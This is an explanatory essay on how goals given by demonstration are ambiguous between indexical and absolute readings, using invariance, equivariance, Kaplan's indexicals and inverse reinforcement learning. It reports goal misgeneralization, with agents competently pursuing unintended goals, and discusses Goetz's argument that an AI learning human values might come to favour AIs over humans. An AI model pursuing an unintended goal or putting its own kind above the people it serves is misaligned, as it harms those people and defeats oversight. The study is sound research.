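# Goals that should change with the setting and goals that should stay fixed: an ambiguity in goals given by example

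## What does it mean to give an agent a goal by example?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is usually anything that observes a situation and acts to bring something about, such as a robot arm, a program moving through a simulated maze, or a person following directions. One way to give an agent a goal is to show it an example. A demonstrator does the task in one place, and the agent must then do the same thing in another.

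An example can leave it unclear what counts as doing "the same thing". Suppose there are two blocks in front of a demonstrator, and she picks up the red one, which is on her left. If she meant "the object on my left", her goal was indexical, meaning that it refers to the standpoint of whoever is acting. If she meant "the red object", her goal was absolute, meaning that it doesn't depend on the actor's standpoint. The demonstration looks the same either way, and the two goals lead to different actions only when something changes, such as when the blocks trade places.

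### The missing picture

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many different end states and is given a description of the one its user wants. For a robot with a camera, this description is often a goal image, a picture of how the scene should look when the task is done.

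During training, such goals are easy to get because they can be taken from recorded behaviour. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, use hindsight relabelling, a standard trick that takes a state from a recording of past behaviour and treats it as if it had been the goal all along. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains its system with the last frame of each demonstration as the goal image. After training, the user has to provide the image, and it is not obvious where they would get it. For example, a photograph of the user's kitchen after tidying exists only once somebody has tidied it. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from the difficulty that often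 nobody can realistically know the exact goal configuration before performing the task.

One way around this is to generate a picture of the goal. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) give an image editor the robot's current view and a written instruction, and the editor produces a picture of the finished scene. The robot's success correlated at about 0.9 with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, and at about zero with photorealism. On chains of five tasks in the simulated benchmark CALVIN, one robot policy succeeded 30.9% of the time with pictures from a small editor the team had tuned for the task, and 4.4% of the time with pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much stronger editor by ordinary standards. So the editor still has to determine which object should end up where.

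*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) takes the same approach for RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 robot tasks that comes without goal images. Its pipeline synthesises one goal image per scene. To guide the synthesis, the team annotated one reference scene per task by hand. The software adapts that annotation to each new scene, so the goal again depends partly on an example from a different scene.

### Do to the radish what you did to the carrot

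Hansen-Estruch and colleagues propose using the example from elsewhere directly. In their illustration, a robot that has learned to dice carrots now finds a radish on the board. There is no picture of the diced radish, but there are pictures of a carrot before and after dicing. The instruction is to do to the radish what was done to the carrot, so the robot has to work out what a diced radish looks like.

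An early version of this idea appears in *Tabletop* (French and Hofstadter, 1991), which describes a computer model of a game for two people, Henry and Eliza, who sit facing each other across a table. Henry touches an object and says "Do this!", and Eliza must do the same thing from her side. As Hofstadter and French (1992) point out in *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop*, she can always touch the same object Henry touched. But if each of them has a coffee cup in front of them and Henry touches his, it seems more natural for her to touch her own cup than to reach across for his. If a fork replaces her cup, she may well reach across.

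Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) objected in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* that goal images in reinforcement learning normally have to come from the agent's own environment. They trained a reward function to compare the agent's view with a goal image from a different environment. In their maze, a picture of a hand making the sign for a letter stood for the room whose colour begins with that letter, and the learned reward matched unseen maze states to the right hand sign 98% of the time. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) extracts a goal from a video of a person in one environment and passes it to a robot's planner in another. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the cracker box is in storage". Writing the list already settles part of what counts as the same thing, since a cereal box would not satisfy it.

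*Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) describes a general shift from using demonstrations as training data to using them to specify the task at the moment of use. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey robots that work this way without changing the weights of their neural networks. They write that a goal image is enough when only the visible endpoint matters, while a full demonstration can also convey a required path or order. They add that one must specify whether the task requires a particular object or allows another to fill its role, which an example alone does not show.

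Even the simplest kind of example needs an initial scene as well as a final one. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) considers a user who pours milk into a bowl. The final scene includes the position and contents of everything in view, most of which has nothing to do with the task. Comparing it with the initial scene shows what changed, but some of those changes are not part of the goal. The carton has lost milk only as a means of filling the bowl, and the user may have nudged the bowl by accident. The paper's system therefore has to ask the user which changes count.

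### Goal rules, invariance and equivariance

A *state* s describes the world at one moment; for a robot, camera images usually stand in for it. A *goal* g is a state that the agent should bring about. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions, and π(a | s, g) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s when its goal is g. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call the pair (s, g) a *task*. They give a reward of 1 for an action that leads to g and 0 for any other action. This reward depends on the g given to the policy, so an agent with the wrong g still receives a reward of 1 for reaching it.

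To specify a goal by example, the user supplies one complete task (s₁, g₁), called the *example task*. The agent is in another state s₂, and its own goal g₂ is unknown.

A *setting* x is the situation in which the agent acts. It consists of the objects, their places and properties, and the agent's position and heading. A *transformation* h turns a setting x into another setting hx, for example by swapping two objects or moving the agent. The *target* is what the agent should reach or bring about in a given setting, and a *goal rule* G is a function that assigns a target G(x) to every setting x. The goal rule specifies the target and the policy gets the agent there, so either can fail while the other works. Adopting a *reading* of an example means choosing a goal rule.

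Now take a passenger in row 12 of an aircraft, and let h move her twelve rows back, to row 24. The instruction "leave by the front door" leads to the same door from both seats. Its goal rule is *invariant* under h:

G(hx) = G(x)

The target in the transformed setting is the original target. "Put your bag under the seat in front of you" works differently. From row 12 the target is the floor under row 11, and from row 24 it is the floor under row 23, which is exactly where the first target lands if one moves it twelve rows back too. This goal rule is *equivariant* under h:

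G(hx) = hG(x)

The right-hand side makes sense only if h applies to targets as well as settings. Here it does, because a shift of twelve rows is defined for a patch of floor as well as for a passenger.

A rule is invariant or equivariant only with respect to a particular transformation, and it may be neither. If the aircraft has exits at rows 1, 14 and 30, "leave by the nearest exit" sends the passenger to row 14 from her first seat and to row 30 from her second seat, which is 12 rows behind the first. An invariant rule would send her to row 14 both times, while an equivariant rule would send her 12 rows further back the second time, to row 26, where there is no exit.

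In the kitchen, h replaces the carrot with a radish. The rule "dice the vegetable on the board" is equivariant under h, because applying h to the original goal, a diced carrot, gives the new goal, a diced radish. Under an invariant rule, the goal would still be a diced carrot, even though the board now holds only a radish.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues use "invariant" and "equivariant" more loosely, for representations that ignore irrelevant factors and adjust to factors that vary between similar tasks. The project page for their method, goal-conditioned bisimulation, shows a robot closing a drawer, where the result is invariant to the drawer's colour and equivariant to its pose. Colour is irrelevant there only because of what the user wants, and in another task it could be the whole goal.

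### Two blocks

A scene with two blocks shows the problem. The agent stands at (0,0) and faces north; the first coordinate counts steps east and the second counts steps north. A red block lies at (−1,1), ahead of the agent and to its left. A blue block lies at (1,1), ahead and to its right. From the same spot and facing the same way, the demonstrator takes the red block.

Both blocks are √2 steps away, so distance does not explain the choice. Call this setting x₀ and the goal rule G. The example shows that G(x₀) is the red block, which is also the block on the left, the more westerly block and the block at (−1,1), but it does not determine G for any other setting.

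Suppose that someone swaps the blocks, so that the red one lies at (1,1) and the blue one at (−1,1). Alternatively, the blocks might stay where they are while the agent walks round to (0,2) and turns to face south, which puts the red block on its right. Or someone might replace the red block with a green one. In each case the agent can easily reach any of the blocks, but it doesn't know which to take. It lacks the value of G(hx), and watching the demonstrator's movements more closely would not supply it. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on robots that imitate demonstrations given at the time of use, similarly observes that in cluttered scenes the same actions may be consistent with different task objectives.

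### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

When a robot misreads the goal in its examples, its skills stay intact, unlike in most failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give that name to cases in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended, though it produced good results throughout training.

In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order with the help of a partner that always took the correct route. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and lost reward along the way, although it could observe the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This second failure was milder, because doing nothing or moving at random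 would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, while following the wrong partner earned a markedly negative total.

Another of their cases is closer to the two blocks, because the goal came from examples at the moment of use. They showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained exactly two unknown letters, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values and then gave the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered 8. The goals "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something before answering" both fit all ten dialogues. A written instruction in the prompt favoured the first, but the model still acted on the second.

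*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals can be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training and still lead to different behaviour outside it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents had consistent preferences in new settings, even though nothing in their training had required those preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, trained most of them on a second such object in a later stage, and then placed each agent in mazes with two objects to choose from. A single score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

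Success on a test can hide this too. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, includes a scene in which the instructed target is always red. A robot with a fixed preference for red blocks would pass even if it ignored the instruction. The benchmark therefore adds a test that changes the target object, where the preference for red no longer helps.

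## Which reading moves and which stays fixed?

A robot that always takes red blocks and a robot that always takes one particular block, which happens to be red, behave alike until somebody repaints the blocks. Both goals are absolute because neither depends on where the robot stands. A goal tied to one spot in the room is also absolute. The demonstrator who took the red block on her left could have meant the indexical goal "the block on my left" or any of three absolute goals: "whatever is red", "that very block" or "whatever is in that place in the room".

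### Four readings of one example

In the original scene the agent stands at (0,0) and faces north, with the red block at (−1,1) and the blue one at (1,1). Let one step be a metre, and call the blocks A and B, so that they keep their names when their colours change. A starts out red and B starts out blue. All four readings select A in the original scene, but they come apart under four transformations:

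| Reading | Swap the blocks | Move the agent to (0,2), facing south | Shift everything, agent included, three metres east | Repaint each block in the other's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block on my left | B, blue, at (−1,1) | B, blue, at (1,1) | A, red, at (2,1) | A, now blue, at (−1,1) |
| Whatever is red | A, red, at (1,1) | A, red, at (−1,1) | A, red, at (2,1) | B, now red, at (1,1) |
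| That very block | A, red, at (1,1) | A, red, at (−1,1) | A, red, at (2,1) | A, now blue, at (−1,1) |
| That place in the room | (−1,1), which holds B | (−1,1), which holds A | (−1,1), which is empty | (−1,1), which holds A, now blue |

An agent facing south has east on its left, so the move puts B on its left instead of A. The shift puts the agent at (3,0), A at (2,1) and B at (4,1). The room stays where it is, and nothing remains at (−1,1). A robot that should pick up whatever lies there has nothing to pick up, but one that only has to drive there still can.

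The move separates "the block on my left" from the other three readings, the shift separates "that place", and the repainting separates "whatever is red". The swap divides the readings into two pairs, so if a user says only what should happen after a swap, two readings are still possible.

If the blocks match in size and wear, the swap and the repainting also produce scenes that look the same, with a blue block at (−1,1) and a red one at (1,1). But "that very block" is the red one after the swap and the blue one after the repainting. A robot therefore cannot follow this reading from the current picture alone. It must have kept track of the block, or the block needs a serial number.

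In *Demonstratives* (1977), the philosopher David Kaplan defends the general idea behind this, that it makes sense to ask whether an individual in one situation is the same individual as one in another. It seems to follow that the world could have all the same qualities but with its individuals exchanged, and he admits that this makes him uncomfortable. For blocks, the consequence is harmless. It just means that a description of the setting has to include which block is which if the goal depends on it.

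### Invariant in one description, equivariant in another

Whether a reading is equivariant or invariant depends on the transformation h and on how one describes the targets. "The block on my left" is therefore not equivariant in itself, nor are the absolute readings invariant in themselves.

For the swap, with targets described as places, h sends (−1,1) to (1,1) and vice versa. The target of "the block on my left" is (−1,1) before and after the swap, so this reading is invariant. The target of "whatever is red" moves from (−1,1) to (1,1), which is where h sends the original target, so this reading is equivariant.

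If we instead describe targets as blocks, the swap exchanges A and B. "The block on my left" refers to the same position but changes from A to B, so it is equivariant. "Whatever is red" selects A both times, even though A has moved, so it is invariant. The two labels are now reversed, although changing the description doesn't change which block the robot reaches for.

One can also describe targets by colour. If someone repaints the blocks and the one on the left changes from red to blue, the goal "the block on my left" is equivariant when one describes its target by colour and invariant when one describes it by place.

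When the agent moves, whether a block's position changes depends on the frame of reference, the coordinate system used to give positions. In the room's frame, whichever block is on the agent's left is at (−1,1) before the move and at (1,1) after it. In the agent's own frame, it is one metre ahead and one metre to the left both times. The red block stays at (−1,1) in the room's frame but goes from the agent's left to its right.

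The two frames are related in a simple way. Let a be the agent's position and heading, and let φₐ(t) be the coordinates of a point t of the room as measured from the agent. If the agent's new position and heading are a′, a target keeps its place in the agent's frame when

φₐ′(t′) = φₐ(t), and therefore t′ = φₐ′⁻¹(φₐ(t))

The function φₐ′⁻¹φₐ carries the agent from its old position and heading to its new ones, so a target fixed in the agent's frame moves through the room exactly as the agent does. Here the motion is a half turn about (0,1), which sends (u,v) to (−u, 2−v). It therefore sends (−1,1) to (1,1), where the agent now finds B.

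Invariance in the agent's frame is therefore the same as equivariance in the room's frame, provided that h applies this half turn to targets. We could instead define h to move only the agent and leave every place in the room fixed. Then hG(x) = G(x), so invariance and equivariance become the same condition, and "the block on my left" fails it.

Even in the agent's frame, "left" specifies a side but not a point. If the agent steps half a metre west from its original spot, the red block is still the one on its left, but it is now half a metre to the left instead of one metre.

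"That place in the room" also depends on a frame of reference. On a ferry, a spot on the cabin floor stays fixed relative to the cabin but moves relative to the harbour. Different people habitually use different frames, so the demonstrator and the robot's designer may not have the same one in mind.

### No red block, or two

Sometimes a reading gives no target. If someone replaces A with a green block, neither "whatever is red" nor "that very block" has a target. "The block on my left" and "that place" both pick out the green block, which may or may not be acceptable to the user.

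If instead someone paints B red too, "whatever is red" fits two blocks. Kaplan describes the same problem with pointing. A person might point at a hallucination, or say "that vine" while pointing at two intertwined vines. In both cases the pointing fails to single anything out, which Kaplan distinguishes from saying "that" without pointing at all, which is incomplete. Similarly, "the block she took" has no target if that block has since burned, but if she hasn't taken a block yet, the robot has no example to interpret.

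The goal rule can allow for such cases by returning a set of candidates, which may be empty or have several members. This keeps the rule mathematically well defined, but it doesn't specify whether the robot should stop, ask or take a substitute. The user's reading must either specify this or leave it to the robot's judgement.

A reading can also combine colour with the agent's standpoint. "The leftmost red one" selects the same block as "whatever is red" under all four transformations in the table, because each leaves exactly one red block. The agent's standpoint matters only when more than one block is red. If both blocks are red, "the leftmost red one" selects A for an agent at (0,0) facing north and B for an agent at (0,2) facing south.

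In another kind of mixture, one criterion takes priority over another. In the table-top game, Eliza seems to look first for the same kind of object and second for one on her own side. When she has no cup, she reaches across for Henry's. If she put the side first, she would touch the fork instead.

### One rule, many referents

Kaplan's essay is mainly about indexical words such as "I", "here" and "now". He distinguishes two kinds of meaning in these words. A word's *character* is the rule that competent speakers know, for example that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its *content* is what the rule supplies on a given occasion, which for "I" is a particular person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John and Mary both say "I am hungry". The sentence has the same character both times, but its content differs because "I" refers to a different person.

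A word's character is a function from contexts to contents, and each content can be represented as a function from circumstances to what the word picks out. An indexical goal behaves like a character. "The block on my left" is one rule, and its target depends on which agent applies it.

The second function explains how a target can vary without any indexical. "Whatever is red" has the same content whoever says it, but that content picks out A before the repainting and B afterwards. In "that very block", by contrast, the word "that" is for Kaplan a kind of indexical, since what it refers to depends on the accompanying pointing. But once the pointing has picked out A, the content is A itself, whatever colour it later has and wherever it ends up.

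A description can be used once, to pick out an object, or applied afresh in every setting. Kaplan invented a word for the first use, "dthat", which turns a description into a name for whatever fits it on that occasion. When the demonstrator says "dthat [the block on my left]", she refers to A, and swapping the blocks doesn't change this. Ordinary English has no such word, so if she says "I want the block on my left" and somebody then swaps the blocks, she may want either A or B.

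Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argues that something is lost when we replace an indexical with a description of the person, time or place. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

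The belief that John Perry is making a mess can explain why Perry stopped, but only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which is again indexical. A belief about the right man, however Perry thought of him, isn't enough. If Perry had mistaken his own reflection for somebody else, he would have had such a belief, but he would have walked faster to catch up. Beliefs about time work the same way. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but get up only on realising that it starts now.

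In a passage that Kaplan quotes, Perry connects this to behaviour. If two people each think "a bear is about to attack me", both curl up and keep still. If both think that the bear is about to attack Perry, Perry curls up and the other person runs for help. Similar behaviour comes from sharing a rule rather than from sharing a belief about the same man.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals are essential to explaining action. Their *Understanding 'I'* (2017), a review of José Bermúdez's book of the same name, gives the example of a man named Herman, who sees that Nora is in danger, believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. His beliefs don't refer to him, so the explanation has no place for an "I". In another of their examples, the beliefs do refer to the agent. François believes that François is about to be shot, and that he will be safe if he ducks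 under the table, so he ducks.

Bermúdez objects that François might believe all this and stay where he is, because he doesn't know that he is François. Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations of action always assume normal conditions. For example, someone who wants water won't pick up the glass if she thinks this would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but not every explanation of drinking has to mention beliefs about torture. They see no reason to treat confusion about one's own identity differently.

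A review of their earlier book *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that people can do many things without thinking about themselves, such as operating a fax machine, but objects that they must still perceive where the buttons are from where they stand. Hearing a bell on one's right involves a standpoint even if the word "I" never comes to mind. The reviewer thinks deliberation involves indexicals, since what a person decides on is her own action.

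Perry's view is closer to his critics' than the debate suggests. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says that many readers took him to require a kind of inner word for "I" or "now", but that he never claimed this. He compares indexicals to bodily movements. Different people can drink a beer by making the same movements, but each drinks a different beer.

For a robot, the dispute is about how it stores the goal, which need not affect the target. Suppose a robot called Unit 7 stores its goal as "the block on Unit 7's left", with no symbol for "I". As long as its software correctly treats Unit 7's position as its own, it will take the same block under all four transformations as a robot that stores "the block on my left". But if an engineer copies the software to Unit 8, "my left" becomes Unit 8's left, while "Unit 7's left" still refers to Unit 7's. Only a transformation that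 replaces the agent can separate these two readings.

### The robot and the coffee

Learning from people always involves such a transformation, because a person gives the example and a robot has to act on it. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward that a person's behaviour was serving. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's behaviour shows that they want coffee. A robot could learn this, but people don't want it to want coffee for itself.

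Suppose Ann fetches herself a coffee, and let h put the robot in her place. Under the reading "I get coffee", the robot should end up with the coffee. This reading is equivariant because the target changes from Ann to the robot along with the agent. The reading "Ann gets coffee" is invariant because Ann should still end up with the coffee when the robot fetches it.

Ann had two roles, though, fetching the coffee and drinking it. The goal "Ann gets coffee" doesn't specify who fetches it, so a robot could satisfy it by waiting for her to go herself. She probably wants a mixed reading, in which the robot takes over the fetching but the coffee is still for her to drink.

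Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the problem by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human. In their game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. As the robot learns more about her preferences, it gets better at serving them, but it never adopts them as preferences about itself.

In one of their examples, the human's preference stays the same when the robot takes her place, but the best action can change. The human can make two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two paperclips if she is acting only for herself. If the robot copied her and made only paperclips, the 90 paperclips would be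 worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50.

### Values learned from people

Some human values refer to the person who has them. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives the example of the drive to eat, which concerns the person's own stomach, so two hungry people want different things. In *On my AI fable and the importance of de re de dicto*, Goetz asks what happens when an AI copies values like this.

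Goetz uses three terms from philosophy. A *de re* attitude is about a particular thing, as in "that very block". A *de dicto* attitude is about whatever fits a description, as in "whatever is red". A *de se* attitude is about oneself. An AI that observes people will notice that they care a great deal about humans. It could interpret this as care for these particular creatures (de re), for any creature with a certain quality (de dicto), or for their own kind (de se).

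As long as humans are the ones who care, all three readings favour humans. If an AI is the one who cares, the de re reading still favours humans. The de dicto reading favours whatever has most of the quality, which might be the AI. The de se reading favours AIs.

Goetz thinks the de se reading is the most probable account of human values. On this view, it would be an odd coincidence if people had picked one species to care about from all those on earth and it happened to be their own. It would also be surprising if every quality people value happened to single out humans. Caring about one's own kind requires no such coincidence, and Goetz adds that evolutionary theory predicts it. If so, an AI that learned human values correctly would end up caring about AIs.

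The argument from coincidence is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't distinguish the cause of an attachment from its object. A duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. It becomes attached to that particular bird, and we don't need a coincidence to explain why. People could have become attached to humans in a similar way, since humans raised them.

*Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) provides some evidence on the de dicto reading. In one study, 250 participants said whom they would save if they had medicine for only one of two patients. The patients were humans with impaired mental capacities and chimpanzees, and participants learned exactly how the capacities compared. When a human and a chimpanzee both had the higher of two levels, 78% favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee did, 66% still favoured the human and 13.6% favoured the chimpanzee.

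Another of their studies, with 253 participants from the United States, included imaginary chimpanzees with mental capacities equal to or higher than a human's. The human was favoured by 70% of participants when the capacities were equal, and by 53.3% when the chimpanzee's were higher, with 28.9% then favouring the chimpanzee. So mental capacity affects the choice, but it is not why most people put humans first. This is evidence against the most obvious version of the de dicto reading, though some other quality could still explain the preference.

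These answers cannot distinguish the de re reading from the de se one, because all the participants were human. "Humans first" and "my own species first" lead a human to the same choice, just as "red" and "on my left" led the demonstrator to the same block. To separate the readings, one has to ask what members of other species should do. Later studies in *Humans first* asked this, and many participants judged that all individuals should put their own species first. Some participants also tended to think that humans are simply worth more. The first view fits Goetz's de se reading and the second fits a de re or de dicto one, so an AI that learned from people would have examples that fit more than one reading.

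The appeal to evolution is also uncertain. According to *Becoming speciesist* (2025), experiments support the idea that children value animals more highly than adults do. This suggests people learn at least part of their preference for humans while growing up, but it doesn't rule out an evolved tendency that develops late.

The step from people's values to the AI's is perhaps the most doubtful one. A commenter on Goetz's post objected that a program using inverse reinforcement learning on a person who wants a cookie will learn "this person gets a cookie", and that making it learn "I get a cookie" would take special work. Whether this is right depends on how the program represents the world. If its states record who has the cookie, the reward it infers will be about that person, but if they record only whether "the agent" has a cookie, the same reward will apply to the program once it is the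 agent.

Goetz replied that the cookie is too simple a case. A helpful robot has to know why the person wants the cookie, how hungry she is and what else she cares about. And often we want an AI to act as a person would, which is different from wanting the person to have something. That is true, but a robot can understand that Ann puts her own family first without favoring a family of its own. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, her preferences are facts about her, and the robot evaluates them from her standpoint. Goetz doubts that an AI could understand human values well enough to serve them while keeping them separate from its own. In a formal game, it is easy to separate "I want coffee" from "Ann wants coffee". A system that learns by imitating people has no such separation built in, so Goetz's doubt applies more strongly to it.

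### Serving whoever is speaking

With coffee, the danger was that the robot would substitute itself for Ann. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and keep Ann as the recipient when the recipient should change. Suppose it learned its job in her kitchen, where every "bring me a coffee" came from her. "Bring it to Ann" and "bring it to whoever is asking" fit the examples equally well. When her colleague Ben asks for a coffee, an assistant that learned the first reading takes it to Ann.

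The transformation here replaces the speaker, and the user wants the target to change with the speaker. In Kaplan's terms, the assistant should learn the character of "me" and apply it to the speaker. If the assistant applied it to itself, it would keep the coffee. So the assistant needs a goal that changes when someone else speaks but stays fixed when another robot takes over the fetching.

The game with the coffee-drinking human doesn't cover this case because it has only one human, with one fixed set of preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending it so that the robot serves a group of people with competing aims. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh Ann's wishes against Ben's when only one cup is left.

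"Whoever is speaking" is also too broad. Few people would want their assistant to obey a voice on television or unlock the medicine cabinet for a visiting child. Recordings raise a further difficulty. Kaplan notes that if an answering machine plays "I am not here now", listeners take "now" to be the time of playback. But if Ann records "bring me a coffee now" at home and the message plays in an empty office, the assistant has to work out which time she meant and where she is.

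## When can examples tell the two readings apart?

A user who has given an ambiguous example can give more, but whether this helps depends on what changes between examples.

### Where the two rules agree

Call the original setting x and its target t, and let every further example take place in a transformed setting hx, for various transformations h. Suppose the demonstrator follows either an equivariant rule E or an invariant rule I. Both give t in the original setting. In a transformed setting,

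E(hx) = ht and I(hx) = t

so the rules agree exactly when ht = t, which means that the transformation leaves the target where it is. Mathematicians call the set of all such transformations the *stabiliser* of t:

Stab(t) = {h : ht = t}

A single example therefore never separates the two rules, because both give t there. Adding examples from the stabiliser doesn't help, however many there are, since the rules give the same target on each. Outside the stabiliser the rules give different targets, so one additional example from there is enough if the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

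Combining transformations from the stabiliser doesn't help distinguish the two readings either. If g and h both leave t in place, then so does h followed by g, because g(ht) = gt = t. Engineers often enlarge a set of examples by applying random combinations of transformations to existing ones. If each transformation leaves the target in place, the enlarged set distinguishes the readings no better than the original.

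Ngairangbam and Spannowsky (2024), in *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*, use the same condition to study neural networks that sort data from particle collisions. They show that an equivariant function takes the same value at X and at gX whenever g is in the stabiliser of that value. Their concern is that a network with the wrong symmetry may treat two inputs alike when it should tell them apart, whereas with goals given by example, the two rules look alike.

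*SymmPI* (2023) proves that the value of an equivariant function at one point fixes its value at every point that the transformations can reach from there. So if the robot knew that the demonstrator's rule was equivariant, and knew which transformation had occurred, one example would determine the goal in every transformed setting. The same is true of an invariant rule. The robot therefore only needs to learn which of the two kinds of rule it has been shown, but no example from the stabiliser can tell it.

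All this assumes that both rules exist, and sometimes the equivariant one doesn't. Suppose that both blocks are red and look identical, and that the robot describes the setting by what its camera sees. Swapping the blocks then leaves the setting unchanged, so hx = x, but still exchanges the two places. A rule that is equivariant under the swap would need a target that the swap leaves in place, so it couldn't pick either block. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, give the general condition: an equivariant function can send x to t only if every transformation that fixes x also fixes t. Their example is the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is symmetric about zero and has its lowest points at 1 and −1. A network equivariant under reflection cannot output either of them, and would return their average, 0. The robot would likewise reach for the empty spot midway between the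 blocks. So if the demonstrator takes the left one of two identical blocks, that single example shows that her rule isn't equivariant under the swap.

### A thousand examples or two

In the two-block scene, the red block is at (−1,1) and the blue one is at (1,1). Suppose we describe targets as places and allow transformations that either swap the two blocks or leave them where they are, and that may also change anything else in the room. Then "whatever is red" is equivariant and "the block on my left" is invariant. The stabiliser of (−1,1) contains every transformation that doesn't swap the blocks.

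Suppose a user records a thousand demonstrations in a thousand rooms. The tables, lamps and demonstrators differ, and a green cup or a yellow sponge often replaces the blue block. But the red block is always at (−1,1), and the demonstrator always takes it. A robot trained on these recordings might become very good at picking up red blocks in unfamiliar rooms, but it would have no evidence about what to do after a swap. The same problem is easier to see when the layouts are nearly identical.

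Another user records two demonstrations a minute apart in the same room and swaps the blocks in between. If the demonstrator reaches for (1,1) the second time, she is following "whatever is red", and if she reaches for (−1,1), she is following "the block on my left". These two examples look much less varied than the other user's thousand, but they distinguish the two readings.

Moving the demonstrator can also produce variety without separating anything. Suppose the readings are now "that very block" and "whatever is one metre ahead of me and one metre to my left". She takes the red block four times:

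- from (0,0), facing north
- from (0,2), facing west
- from (−2,2), facing south
- from (−2,0), facing east

She has walked all round the block, but it was always one metre ahead and one metre to her left, because her positions and headings differ by quarter turns about the block, which leave the block in place. If she had faced south at (0,2) instead of west, the spot ahead and to her left would have been (1,1), where the blue block lies, and her choice would have separated the readings.

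### What a separating example is worth

Separating examples may be rare if nobody looks for them. If 1% of demonstrations separate the readings and the user collects 50 at random, the probability that none of them does is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If only 1% of demonstrations separate the two readings, 50 independent demonstrations will probably give no evidence about which reading the user meant. The probability of this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and it takes 299 demonstrations to bring it below 5%. If 10% of demonstrations separate the readings, the probability for 50 is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The user can also avoid the problem by choosing demonstrations that separate the readings.

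Demonstrators make mistakes too, so a separating example may point the wrong way. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 on the wrong reading and 0.1 on the right one, and that the demonstrator takes the wrong block 5% of the time. If she then takes the block that the right reading predicts, Bayes' rule gives this reading a probability of

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68

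After a second such example, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.95²) / (0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.09025 / 0.0925 ≈ 0.98

The calculation is easier in odds. The right reading starts at 1 to 9, and each of these examples multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. An example from the stabiliser multiplies them by 1, because both readings predict the same block with the same probability, so even a thousand such examples leave the odds at 1 to 9.

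The second example helps this much only if the demonstrator's mistakes are independent. If she confuses the colours because of the lamp above the table, she may well make the same mistake twice. It may also be hard to get two examples that separate the readings. If each random demonstration has a 1% chance of separating them, the chance of getting at least two in 50 demonstrations is only about 9%.

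Trained neural networks can need far more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that train on many randomly generated levels, such as mazes. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one. Any other level is "distinguishing" and is the counterpart of a separating example.

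They prove that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are too rare. In their setup, scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may stop at that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so the team also ran experiments.

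In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Other researchers had earlier succeeded with 2% in the video game CoinRun but hadn't tried smaller shares. An ideal reasoner would have needed only a few mazes that distinguish the two goals, and even 1% of a long training run is many more than that.

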